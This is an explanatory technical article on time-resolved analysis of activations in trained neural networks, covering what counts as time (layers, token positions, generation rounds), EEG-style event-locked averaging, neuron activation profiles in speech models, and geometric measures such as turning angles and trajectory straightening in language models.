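# Time-resolved analysis of activations in trained neural networks

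## What counts as time in a network

Time-resolved analysis of activations is the study of how the numbers inside a trained neural network change from one step of its computation to the next. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a sound recording, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Training sets the constants in those operations, called weights, by adjusting them over many examples. The intermediate results are called activations, and an analyst can save all of them. Many researchers take activations from one place in the network and study what information they carry. In time-resolved work, researchers keep the activations in sequence and study when a piece of information appears, how long an input continues to have an effect, or what rule leads from one set of activations to the next. Most of the methods come from neuroscience,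 signal processing and dynamical systems theory, which is the mathematics of things that change according to a rule.

"Time" in a network refers to the order of steps in its computation, since its output does not normally depend on a clock. There is usually more than one such order.

### Units, layers and the residual update

A language model is a network that predicts how a text continues. Before the network computes anything, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. In an example from *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025), "Hello world!" becomes three tokens with the numbers 7592, 2088 and 999. A lookup table then gives each token a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called its embedding.

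Each slot in such a list is a unit, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input at a given step. Usage varies a little. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reserves "neuron" for values that have just passed through a nonlinear function inside a layer, and calls the rest units or dimensions. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) uses "unit" as a neuroscientist would, for a recording channel. All the activations recorded at one step make up a state, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

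A layer is one stage of the computation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models now use. A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention brings in numbers from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward part works on each position separately. In models that generate text, attention lets each position take in numbers only from itself and earlier positions. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from the embeddings to a probability for every possible next token.

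What a layer does to the state fits on one line:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

Here h(l) is the state that enters layer l, and f_l is everything that layer l computes from it. The layer adds this result to h(l). If two units have values 1.0 and −0.5 and the layer computes 0.2 and 0.1 for them, the next layer receives 1.2 and −0.4. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Because of attention, f_l at one position also depends on the states at earlier positions, so the equation is complete only if h(l) stands for the states at all positions together.

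### Depth, input position and iteration

Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 units in its residual stream. Suppose it processes the sentence "He fished from the bank" and each word is one token. The forward pass produces 33 states at each of the five positions, counting the embedding as the starting state. Together they form a grid of words by layers, with 165 states, or 675,840 activations.

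The depth axis follows one word through the layers. For "bank" it gives a trajectory, an ordered series of states, with 33 points. At first "bank" has the same vector whether the text is about money or rivers. Attention then adds information from "fished", which changes the state. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes work by Lepori and colleagues on Gemma2-9B, in which the state at "bank" mixed the two meanings in shallow layers and settled on the river meaning only deep in the network. Depth trajectories are easy to collect in large numbers. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) uses 25,268 of them, each with 13 points in 768 dimensions, although each is an average over a token's occurrences rather than the path of a single occurrence.

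The input axis holds the layer fixed and moves along the words. At layer 10 there are five states, from "He" to "bank". A transformer computes each of them from the states at layer 9, and the hardware can compute all five at once. The layer 10 state at "the" does not feed into the layer 10 state at "bank", so the five are not successive states of one thing. Word order enters through backward-only attention and through positional encodings, which are patterns of numbers that Vaswani and colleagues added to the embeddings so that the network could use order. Mozer and colleagues conclude that, unless the whole chain of updates reduces to a simpler one-step formula, any running summary that the network has to update word by word must move to a deeper layer with each update, and eventually the layers run out.

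The iteration axis counts repeated passes through the network. Given "He fished from the bank", the model gives probabilities for the next word. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Three rounds might add "until it rained". *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) uses "horizontal trajectory" for the path of the newest token's state over these rounds at a fixed layer, and "vertical trajectory" for the path of one token's state through the layers.

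During generation, the iteration axis and the input axis nearly coincide, because each round adds one position. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) relies on this. The model first generates a complete answer, then processes the prompt and answer together in a single forward pass, from which the analyst saves the final-layer states. With five prompt tokens and three generated ones, the pass covers eight positions and the trajectory has four states, one at "bank" (the last word of the prompt) and one at each new word. However, the two axes are not interchangeable when someone alters a state. During generation, a small change may lead to a different next word, which then alters everything after it. In the single pass, the words are already fixed, so the change cannot affect them.

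A recurrent network reads the same sentence one word at a time. Its update is s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t), where x_t is the word at position t and s_t is the state after it. Five words give five states, and here each state is used to compute the next. Input position and iteration are the same axis while words are arriving, but the network can keep iterating after the last word. A network with one recurrent layer has almost no depth axis, while a stack of three such layers has a depth of three at every word.

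### Shared and layer-specific weights

The function f_l has a subscript because a transformer uses different weights in every layer, though it uses the same weights at every position. The rule that carries "bank" from layer 3 to layer 4 is therefore different from the one that carries it from layer 20 to layer 21. Jaca and colleagues call the map through the layers non-autonomous, the mathematical term for a rule that changes from step to step. A recurrent network, by contrast, applies the same f at every step.

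A recurrent network applies the same rule at every step, so one can ask where it would end up if it ran forever. That question has no answer for a transformer such as Llama 3.1 8B, because its 32 layers don't determine what a 33rd would do. The difference also affects how much data an analyst needs, since every step of a recurrent network provides a new sample of the same rule, whereas a step between two transformer layers provides direct evidence about those two layers only. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* therefore fits separate coefficients for each layer.

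Whether a unit can be compared with "the same" unit a layer later depends on the architecture. In a plain layered network without the addition step, it cannot, because unit 17 of layer 3 and unit 17 of layer 4 share only a number, and the layers may not even have the same width. In a transformer, the addition carries each slot of the residual stream forward, so the difference between h(l+1) and h(l) has a clear meaning. But Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with all the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In that sense, the curve of a single unit through depth reflects a somewhat arbitrary choice of coordinates, and measures that use the whole state are usually safer.

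Looped transformers fall in between. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) applies one block repeatedly, with the same weights each time, to revise the vectors at all positions in parallel. The recurrence runs over depth, not over the words, and the network receives separate coordinates for position and step. Huginn, the looped model in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026), has unshared layers at the start and end, with a shared core between them that runs many times. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) counts each pass through a layer as a virtual layer, so two layers that run eight times make sixteen.

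An analyst of such a model can save a state after each virtual layer or once per loop, and the two records may look quite unlike. In three of the four models that Blayney and colleagues tested, each layer in the loop settles towards its own fixed point, a state that a further loop leaves unchanged. Saved once per loop, the state appears to come to rest. Saved after every layer, it goes round and round the same circuit. Both descriptions are correct. (The fourth model, Ouro, keeps drifting.)

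### Steps without seconds

None of the three axes is measured in seconds. Faster hardware shortens a forward pass without changing the activations. The gap between layers 3 and 4 has no length to compare with the gap between layers 4 and 5, and plots space layers equally only for convenience. Tokens are also uneven, since one may be a comma and the next a long word. Speech models come closest to measuring real time because each input position covers a fixed stretch of sound, but those are seconds of recording, not computation. Terms such as speed, duration and frequency therefore need a unit like "per layer" or "per token" when applied to a network.

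The number of steps can also differ between positions, so step 3 may be the last for one word and a midpoint for another. Dehghani and colleagues built a network that can stop updating some positions before others. On a set of question-answering tasks, it averaged 2.3 steps per position when the answer needed one supporting fact, 3.1 when it needed two and 3.8 when it needed three.

### How brain recordings divide time

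Brain recordings do come with a clock, though its fineness depends on the method.

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages between electrodes on the scalp with millisecond resolution. The signals are noisy, and *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (Razmara, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives their typical size as 5 to 20 microvolts, compared with 50 to 100 for a blink or muscle twitch. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the weak magnetic fields that electrical currents in the brain produce outside the head. It has the same time resolution as EEG, and the skull blurs its signals less. Electrocorticography (ECoG) also has millisecond resolution, but its electrodes sit directly on the surface of the brain, where each picks up signals from a small patch of tissue. Surgeons place them mostly in patients they are already treating for epilepsy. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures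 changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds. A scanner commonly images the whole brain only once every second or two, so fMRI shows where activity occurs more precisely than when.

Caplette and Gosselin (2026), in *Time²*, distinguish stimulus time, the moment at which a piece of information reaches the eye, from processing time, the course of the brain's work on that information after it arrives. Recognising an object usually takes around 100 to 150 milliseconds of processing. Meanwhile the object stays in view, often for hundreds of milliseconds, and more light keeps coming in. Caplette and Gosselin say researchers often confuse the two kinds of time, which is easy to do because both can be plotted in milliseconds. VanRullen and MacDonald, for example, showed people a disc that flickered at random and computed the average EEG response to a rise in brightness.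 The response oscillated at about 10 cycles a second. These cycles lie in processing time, because the averaging merged all moments of the stimulus. Neri and Levi found that whether viewers detected a figure was most strongly related to brightness about 160 milliseconds after the stimulus began. Those 160 milliseconds are stimulus time, because they mark when the brightness was shown.

Caplette and Gosselin propose to measure both when information arrives and when the brain processes it. They reveal random parts of a face at random moments, record MEG, and estimate how the brain processes what arrived at each moment, which gives a two-dimensional map of the two times. The maps are often far from the plain diagonal that would appear if a brain area processed all information with the same delay.

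The grid of words and layers in a transformer is a similar map, with input position corresponding to stimulus time and depth to processing time. The parallel helps keep the two apart, but in a brain both unfold in the same physical time, so a listener is still processing the first word when the second arrives. A transformer that receives a whole sentence can process all the words in layer 1 at once, then all of them in layer 2. A standing objection to comparisons between networks and brains is that layers may not be a valid substitute for milliseconds at all.

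### Why the methods come from neuroscience

People had been recording human EEG for most of a century before transformers existed. They had very noisy data from many channels over time and knew little about the wiring underneath, so they had to develop methods for getting reliable findings. Razmara and colleagues cover many of these methods, including averaging around an event, decoding a stimulus from many channels, and using permutation tests to guard against chance results across thousands of comparisons. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) argues more generally that neuroscientists already know many of the problems and pitfalls of explaining artificial networks.

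*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) includes a table that matches neuroscience methods with methods for analyzing artificial networks. Decoding from brain activity corresponds to training classifiers on a network's activations, and electrical or optical stimulation of neurons corresponds to deleting or replacing activations. Principal component analysis, which reduces many channels to a few, is used in both fields. Averaging over repeated runs to remove measurement noise is much less useful in a network, because the same input gives the same activations every time, apart from small numerical effects. Averaging over different inputs is still useful for finding what they have in common.

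### What to settle before recording

The analyst first has to choose a time axis, because "late" can mean a deep layer, a word far into the text or a late round of generation, and a finding that holds for one may fail for the others. The analyst also needs an event to count from. In the fishing sentence, this could be "bank" or "fished", the word that makes "bank" more likely to mean a riverbank. If the tokenizer splits the chosen word, the analyst also has to decide whether the event falls on the first piece or the last.

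The claim that the river meaning becomes readable from the state at "bank" only in deep layers is about what that state contains. According to Mozer and colleagues, Lepori's group also showed that this delay leads to mistakes at later words, where the shallow layers cannot use the settled meaning. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the same kind of mistake when it first took a fisherman's bank for a riverbank and then answered that he would very likely find a cash machine there. A trajectory alone cannot show that the delay causes the mistake. The analyst also has to change the state at "bank" and see whether the answer changes.

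## Recording activations and averaging them around an event

Once the time axis and the event are chosen, the simplest analysis is to align the activations from many inputs at the event and average them. Neuroscientists do the same with EEG and call the result an event-related potential (ERP). In the procedure Razmara and colleagues describe, the researcher marks the moment of each stimulus, cuts the recording into stretches that start before the stimulus and end after it, subtracts from each stretch its average voltage before the stimulus, and averages the stretches point by point. Averaging preserves brain activity that follows the stimulus at a fixed delay, while unrelated activity shrinks towards zero because it is positive in some stretches and negative in others. Researchers name the peaks in the averaged curve after their polarity and rough timing. The N400, for example, is a negative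 peak about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word, and its size depends on how badly the word fits the sentence.

For one unit in a network, the event-locked average is

E(k) = [a_1(t_1 + k) + … + a_n(t_n + k)] / n − b(k)

Here a_i is the unit's activation for input i, t_i is the position of the event in that input, k counts steps before or after the event, and b(k) is a baseline. To see how the result changes with depth, the analyst keeps k at 0 and repeats the calculation at every layer.

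A network's activations do not vary between runs for the same input, so this average removes variation between inputs rather than recording noise. *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* (Krug, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues, 2021) averages a network's responses to one speech sound over many speakers, which removes the differences between voices. Those differences are part of the network's computation, so someone studying accents would group the same recordings by speaker to keep them.

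### Choosing the layer output and the position

Software packages differ in what they count as a layer. Krug (2024), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, recommends recording after the activation function, the nonlinear step at the end of a layer, because that step gives a deep network most of its expressive power. If several operations form one module, the module's output is usually enough. Normalisation and dropout layers can be skipped, since they add nothing to what the previous layer computed. The raw output scores (logits) are more useful than the probabilities. When Krug and colleagues previously used probabilities, each group of inputs had one value near 1 and the rest near 0, so all the groups were almost equally far apart.

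In a transformer, the analyst also has to choose whether to record the residual stream or what each layer adds to it. Because the stream is a running sum, a large average at layer 20 may come from a much earlier layer. The stream is the right thing to save for studying when a piece of information becomes available to later layers, while the separate layer outputs are better for finding which layer supplied it.

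Where to mark the event depends on how information travels along the input. With backward-only attention, activations before the event cannot depend on it. If the tokenizer splits the word of interest, the last piece is the only one whose activations can depend on the whole word, so it is a good place to mark the event. A convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors called filters along its input, often computes each value from input on both sides, so its activations can change before the event even without prediction.

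### Defining the event and cutting the window

An event can be defined by an annotation, such as the start of a word in a transcript, or by the network's own output, such as the step at which it writes the letter b. If the analyst groups inputs by annotation, the average describes the network's response to a sound that was present, including the cases it got wrong, whereas grouping by output describes what the network does when it gives a particular answer. Krug suggests splitting each output group into correct and incorrect cases to study the errors separately.

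In the speech networks, one output step depends on 206 steps of the recording, called its receptive field, and Krug, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues cut their data into windows of exactly that length. A shorter window would leave out input that the network uses, and a longer one would waste computation. A transformer has no such limit, because everything earlier in the text can affect its activations, but it helps to include a few positions before the event as a check. If two groups of sentences already differ before the word that is supposed to separate them, that difference comes from the context.

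### Aligning, and how many inputs to average

If the variation unrelated to the event has a standard deviation of σ and is independent across inputs, averaging over n inputs leaves an error of about σ/√n. With σ = 2 and 100 inputs, the error is about 2/10 = 0.2. Halving it takes 400 inputs.

The formula fails when the inputs have something irrelevant in common. In TIMIT, a collection of 6,300 English speech recordings, all 630 speakers read the same two sentences. Averaging hundreds of recordings of one sentence removes the differences between voices but keeps the effects of that sentence's particular words.

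Misalignment blurs the average. Suppose a unit responds with a height of 1 for a single frame, and the estimated event times are wrong by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 frames equally often. In each of those five frames, only a fifth of the inputs contribute a 1, so the average shows a response of height 0.2 that lasts five frames. Adding inputs makes this blurred curve more precise but does not sharpen it. With the 100 inputs above, the remaining error is 0.2, which is as large as the blurred response but only a fifth of the aligned peak. Reducing the error to a fifth of the blurred response would take 2,500 inputs.

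A constant error does much less harm. If every event time is three frames late, the peak keeps its height and shape, and only its position is wrong.

In text, the token's index aligns the recordings along the input axis, but they can still be misaligned in depth. If the network disambiguates "bank" at layer 12 in some sentences and at layer 20 in others, the average over sentences will rise gradually between those layers, even if the change is abrupt in each sentence.

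Krug tested alignment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after placing each digit at a random spot in a larger empty image. Without alignment, the average image for each digit was a shapeless blur. Alignment also reduced the number of images needed for a representative average. For the digit 0 in its usual central position, about 1% of the roughly 6,000 images gave an average that looked the same as the full one. Randomly placed zeros needed about 10% with alignment and 56% without it. The gap was smaller when Krug measured the error numerically, partly because the plots had stretched the faint unaligned averages to full contrast. In tests on speech sounds, neither the size of a group nor its variance reliably predicted how many examples it needed. A practical check is to draw several random subsets and see whether their averages agree.

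### Subtracting a baseline

EEG researchers subtract the voltage before the stimulus because recordings drift, for instance when a person sweats. A network does not drift, and subtracting its state at the previous word would bring that word's content into the result. It is usually better to subtract an average over other inputs, taken at the same layer and the same offset from the event. If a unit averages 5.3 for the sound "t" and 5.0 for speech in general, the difference of 0.3 is specific to "t".

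Krug compares two ways of computing the baseline. Averaging over the whole data set takes a lot of computation and lets a very common group dominate, so every other group ends up being compared with that one. Krug prefers to average the group averages, which gives each group the same weight, so small groups count for more than their share of the data. The choice of groups also matters, because a baseline made only from sounds similar to "t" brings out small differences that a baseline from all speech would hide.

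The baseline can change conclusions about which groups are similar. In one of Krug's examples, three groups have average activations of (1.0, 1.2), (2.0, 1.0) and (1.4, 2.0). Their cosine distances, which depend only on the angles between them, lie between 0.004 and 0.121. Subtracting the common average raises these distances to between 1.29 and 1.69 but leaves the straight-line distances unchanged. Krug considers the wider range a benefit because it makes the groups easier to tell apart. However, much of the increase comes from the subtraction itself. It makes the three vectors add up to zero, so they cannot all point in the same direction, and if they are equally long, their cosine distances average exactly 1.5. Large distances after this step are therefore weak evidence that the network itself separates the groups.

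### Neuron activation profiles

Krug and Stober adapted the ERP method to artificial networks in a 2017 conference paper, *Adaptation of the Event-Related Potential Technique for Analyzing Artificial Neural Networks*. Most of the work that followed was on speech recognition, where the usual ways of explaining a network are hard to use. A heat map is easy to understand on a photograph, but few people can read one on a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each sound frequency over time.

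Krug and Stober (2018), in *Introspection for convolutional automatic speech recognition*, aligned spectrograms at the moment that most influenced the predicted letter and then averaged them. Krug, Knaebel and Stober (2018), in *Neuron Activation Profiles for Interpreting Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, averaged hidden-layer activations instead. A neuron activation profile is the average activation of every unit in a layer over a group of inputs, minus a baseline. The first version of this method had no alignment step and sorted each filter's averaged values by size, which made groups comparable but discarded the values' order in time.

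In *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2020) restored the order by also aligning the hidden layers. The 2021 article refined the method and renamed the result a saliency-adjusted profile. Saliency here is a gradient that measures how much the score of the network's chosen output would change if one activation changed slightly.

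For each window, the 2021 procedure computes the saliency of every activation in a layer and smooths it slightly to suppress isolated spikes. It then multiplies the magnitude of the saliency by the activation, because an output can be very sensitive to units that are not active. The procedure centres the window on the time at which this product is largest, cutting off the data that now falls outside the window on one side and filling the gap on the other with zeros.

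After averaging and subtracting the baseline, the researchers scale the group's average saliency to between 0 and 1 and multiply the profile by it. A unit with a value of 0.8 and a saliency of 0.1 ends up at 0.08, below a unit with a value of 0.3 and a saliency of 1. The weighting helps identify what the network uses for its output, but it makes values near zero ambiguous, because the unit may have responded as it does to any input or may have responded strongly without affecting the output. The unadjusted average is therefore worth keeping too.

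### How well the alignment worked

Krug, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues trained two networks, one with 6 layers and one with 12, to predict phonemes (basic speech sounds) from spectrograms with one step every 8 milliseconds. Most layers in the deeper network had 256 filters. TIMIT comes with annotations of when each phoneme occurs, so the researchers could check the alignment by measuring how often the predicted phoneme was the one at the centre of the window.

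| | 6 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct phoneme at the centre before alignment | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Correct phoneme at the centre after alignment | 59.3% | 38.8% |
| Correct phoneme within 16 milliseconds of the centre | 80.3% | 58.6% |
| Average error after alignment | 26 ms | 37 ms |

The best possible score was 93.6%, because in the remaining windows the predicted phoneme did not occur at all.

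The low starting figures exaggerate the improvement, at least for the deeper network. Krug later found that that network's unaligned averages already had much the same patterns as the aligned ones, only shifted in time. The network produced its outputs with a fairly constant offset, which put the wrong phoneme at the centre of the average without blurring it.

The researchers suspect that the deeper network did worse because it had memorised its training data and could name a sound without relying on the moment when it occurred. If so, the problem lies in the network and the alignment is correct. The same figures could also result if the gradient were a poorer guide in a deeper network. The errors were largest for closures, the brief silences before sounds such as "p" and "t". The researchers expected the network to be using the sound that follows, but did not find this when they checked.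 Krug advises using known event times wherever they exist and saliency only where they don't.

### What the profiles showed

The input layer's profiles matched what phoneticians would expect. The vowels in "father" and "cat" both had a band of strong frequencies near 700 hertz, and a second band near 1,200 hertz for "father" and 1,900 hertz for "cat". The profile for the letter a looked like the vowel in "cat" because that pronunciation was more common in the averaged data.

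For hidden layers, the researchers grouped similar profiles into clusters and computed a silhouette score, which is high when the members of a cluster are much closer to each other than to the nearest other cluster. They tested this method on networks whose first five layers had been pretrained on phonemes before learning to predict letters, so layer 5 should separate phonemes best. Averaged over four clustering settings, the scores at layer 5 were 0.15 and 0.16 for the two pretrained networks and 0.09 for an ordinary one. But the ordinary network scored higher at the two stricter settings, so the result depends on the clustering setting.

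The score was a poor guide to whether the clusters were meaningful. In the ordinary 12-layer letter network, phonemes scored lowest at layer 5, yet the clusters there included nasal sounds such as "n" and "ng", hissing sounds such as "s" and "sh", and a group of "k", "p", "b" and "g". Letters scored higher at that layer, but only the rare letter j stood apart. Krug and Stober found a similar problem in 2020 with an 11-layer network trained on LibriSpeech, a different collection of recordings. Phonemes scored highest at layer 9, but the clusters there were large and did not match any phonetic categories. Recognisable categories appeared only from layer 10 on.

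These results therefore don't show that speech networks in general represent phonemes at a particular depth. The two studies used different recordings, and the 2020 phoneme labels came from a program that predicted pronunciations from spelling, while the 2021 labels came from the recordings.

Krug's thesis extends the method to image networks and arranges units on a flat map, coloured by their average activation, much like EEG scalp maps. Krug uses these maps to find mislabelled data and possible bias, and to follow a network through training. Krug makes only a modest claim for the ERP comparison, calling the connection between networks and brains mostly narrative and noting that people also align and average images to reduce noise. Other researchers have averaged convolutional activations to imitate a brainstem recording.

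### What an average can hide

Suppose a unit's activation is +1 when "bank" means a riverbank and −1 when it means a financial bank. Over equal numbers of both, the average is 0, so the unit appears not to respond to the word. But its standard deviation is 1, while a unit that did not respond would have a standard deviation near 0. Plotting the standard deviation next to the average distinguishes the two units. The plot does not show which property of the inputs the variation depends on, so the next step is to look at the individual values or split the inputs by a property that might matter.

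In Krug's experiment, for example, the alignment centred some sevens on the lower end of the long stroke and others near the corner at the top, so the average contained two overlapping sevens, a shape that none of the inputs had. The average for the digit 9 was unrecognisable. Krug suspects that the network had learned to recognise the other nine digits and called everything else a 9, in which case there would have been no common feature to align on.

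If there are no labels for splitting a group, a clustering algorithm can look for subgroups. Krug warns that the result depends on the layer. Early layers mostly reflect simple patterns, and late layers may just reproduce the classes the network was trained to predict.

### Fitting a regression to generated text

Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues (2023) based the experiments in *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks* on fMRI instead of EEG. In a basic fMRI experiment, a person alternates between periods with and without a task, and the researcher looks for places in the brain whose signal rises and falls with the schedule. Nencka and colleagues applied this method to Galactica-125M, a small language model from Meta. Each experiment alternated 11 "off" blocks with 10 "on" blocks. In each block, the model received one prompt and generated up to 10 tokens. The "on" prompts covered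 a single subject, such as pathology or archaeology, and the "off" prompts covered a mix of other topics.

At each generated token, the researchers saved 259,744 layer outputs. They fitted a separate regression to each one:

y_t = b_0 + b_1 x_t + error

Here y_t is the output at token t, and x_t is 1 in an "on" block and 0 in an "off" block. An output counted as active if b_1 passed a strict significance threshold adjusted for the number of outputs.

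With only these two terms, b_1 is the average over "on" tokens minus a baseline, the average over tokens in the "off" blocks. If those averages are 1.4 and 1.1, b_1 is 0.3. Unlike averaging, regression can include further terms, for example for word frequency or for a second event that overlaps with the first.

Medical imaging and pathology had the most active outputs in common, and random prompts produced few active outputs. The researchers repeated all the experiments five times with new prompts. Active outputs overlapped much more between repeats of the same subject than between different subjects. For each subject, the researchers listed the outputs that were active in at least three of four repeats, then used the lists to identify the subject of the fifth repeat. They picked the list with the largest share of active outputs, which gave the right answer for all five subjects.

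These repeats are better evidence than the threshold. An experiment with up to 210 tokens has only 21 separate prompts, and the tokens generated from one prompt share most of their context. Nencka and colleagues mention that attention may make successive values similar, but their regression has no term for this similarity, and a test that treats such tokens as independent will tend to find too many active outputs. The subjects also differ in vocabulary, so an active output may respond to particular words rather than to pathology as a topic.

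The regression also assumes that a response is constant throughout a block. A unit that is active only at the first token and one whose activation builds up slowly could get the same b_1. Replacing the single "on" term with a separate term for each of the ten token positions would distinguish them.

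## Measuring how much activations change from step to step

An event-locked average shows how strongly each unit responds at each step. It does not show how far the whole state moves between steps, or whether it keeps moving in the same direction. The measures that do this start from the displacement

d_l = h(l+1) − h(l)

which lists the change in every unit across layer l. On the input axis, the two states belong to neighbouring words at the same layer instead.

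### Four measures on one short path

The length of a vector v, written ‖v‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The dot product a·b is the sum of the products of matching entries. These two operations are enough to define all four measures:

step length = ‖d_l‖

relative step = ‖d_l‖ / ‖h(l)‖

cosine similarity = h(l)·h(l+1) / (‖h(l)‖ ‖h(l+1)‖)

turning angle = arccos[d_(l−1)·d_l / (‖d_(l−1)‖ ‖d_l‖)]

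Cosine similarity is 1 when two states point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The turning angle, which many papers call curvature, is the angle between two successive displacements, so it needs three states.

Suppose a network with two units passes through the states (1,0), (2,0), (4,0) and (4,4). Its displacements are (1,0), (2,0) and (0,4).

| Step | Step length | Relative step | Cosine similarity | Turning angle |
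|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) to (2,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | none yet |
| (2,0) to (4,0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0° |
| (4,0) to (4,4) | 4 | 1 | 0.71 | 90° |

A cosine similarity of 0.71 means that the state has rotated 45 degrees around the origin. The turning angle at the same step is 90 degrees because it measures the change in the state's direction of travel.

### Why growth can pass for faster processing

Step length doubles at every layer, but the first two steps change only the size of the state. In GPT-2, each layer begins by normalising its input, which means subtracting the mean of the entries and rescaling them to a standard size. This turns (1,0), (2,0) and (4,0) into the same vector, so attention would receive the same input from all three. Plotting only step length could mislead someone into concluding that the last layer has four times as much effect as the first.

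*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that residual streams in real models also grow with depth. The same update changes the direction of a larger state less. For example, adding (0,1) to (1,0) turns it by 45 degrees, but adding (0,1) to (4,0) turns it by only 14 degrees. Later layers therefore have to write larger updates to turn the state by the same angle, so an increase in step length is weak evidence that they process more.

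The relative step corrects for this growth, but it does not distinguish growth from a change of direction. In the example, it is 1 every time. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so growth alone does not change it.

Large activations that hardly change make both measures understate changes in the rest of the state. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, point out that such components often dominate a state. If the example had a third unit fixed at 100, the relative steps would fall to about 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and the last cosine similarity would rise from 0.71 to 0.999. Step lengths and turning angles would stay the same, because the constant cancels in the subtraction.

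A different weakness of the turning angle is that it ignores distance. A displacement of 0.001 in a random direction counts as much as one of length 4, so at a layer that barely changes the state, the angle may be little more than rounding error. Leaving out steps below some minimum length is sensible.

Rotating the whole space leaves all four measures unchanged, so they do not depend on the choice of coordinates. For the same reason, they cannot show what changed. For example, all four can have the same values whether a state moves towards the river meaning of "bank" or the financial meaning.

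### How sharply random data turn

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. A state that takes random steps therefore turns by about 90 degrees each time, which would look like a sharp turn on paper.

If the states themselves are random and unrelated, the angle is even larger, about 120 degrees. Each state is the end of one displacement and the start of the next, so a unit that happens to be high goes up and then comes down again. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The human language processing system straightens natural speech*, derived a formula that covers both cases. If each value in a signal equals φ times the previous value plus a random term, the average turning angle is

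θ = arccos[(φ − 1)/2]

Unrelated states have φ = 0, which gives an angle of 120 degrees, and a random walk has φ = 1, which gives 90 degrees. With φ = 0.5, the angle is about 104 degrees. A fall from 120 to 90 degrees may therefore mean only that successive states have become more alike. An average angle clearly below 90 degrees is better evidence that the path keeps its direction.

The angle also depends on the sampling rate. When Xu and colleagues kept fewer of the successive states of WavLM, a speech network, the angles grew at every layer. Angles between successive words are therefore not directly comparable with angles between successive tokens or sound frames.

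### Turning angles across layers

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, measured how much a prompt's activations turn as they pass through three small models, GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They wrote 150 short prompts in five groups. Activations turned by an average of 0.71 to 0.83 radians (41 to 48 degrees) for prompts that needed several steps of reasoning, and 0.54 to 0.61 radians for analogies. For prompts that differed only slightly in wording, such as "cat" and "a cat", they turned by 0.27 to 0.31 radians (15 to 18 degrees). In an untrained network, the groups differed by less than 0.05 radians. Pandey and colleagues suggest that the turning angle could indicate how complex a task is without labelled data.

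The groups differ in more than complexity, though. For prompts with several tokens, the researchers averaged the states over all positions before measuring the angle, while for single-word concepts they used the state at one position. Averaging first can straighten the path. If one token's state moves by (1,1) and then (1,−1), and another's moves by (1,−1) and then (1,1), each path turns by 90 degrees, but their average moves by (1,0) twice and does not turn. Differences in vocabulary and prompt length may also matter.

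They also report three phases in the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers. In GPT-2, it was 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the network, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter. In the untrained network it stayed above 0.92 throughout, so high similarity does not indicate useful computation. All of these results need to be repeated on larger models and more varied text, especially since the caption of a figure on ambiguous words refers to "mock data".

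### Do sentences follow straighter paths in deeper layers?

The best-known use of the turning angle is on the input axis, and the idea behind it comes from vision research. The image on the retina changes from moment to moment in ways that are hard to extrapolate. Hénaff and colleagues proposed that the visual system transforms the sequence of images into a straighter path, so that extending the line roughly predicts what comes next. They found support in experiments on human perception and in recordings from early visual areas of macaques. They did not find straightening in AlexNet, an image network trained to name objects, and suggested that it might only arise in systems trained to predict.

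*Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories* (Hosseini and Fedorenko, 2023) tested the idea on language models because they are trained to predict. Hosseini and Fedorenko ran 8,408 sentences of 6 to 19 words through the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. At each layer, they averaged the turning angles along the sentence and subtracted the average at the first layer. The angles fell from the early layers to the middle ones. After that, some sentences' trajectories stayed straight and others became more curved again, perhaps because the network has to turn its states back into words. An untrained copy showed no systematic change.

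Straightening also increased with model size across five models with 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters. To separate the effect of size from that of training, Hosseini and Fedorenko trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on different amounts of text. After training on 1 million words, the model hardly straightened sentences. Straightening increased with 10 million words and again with 100 million, but did not change further with 1 billion. If the extra text still improved the model's predictions, as it normally would, something other than straightening must explain that improvement.

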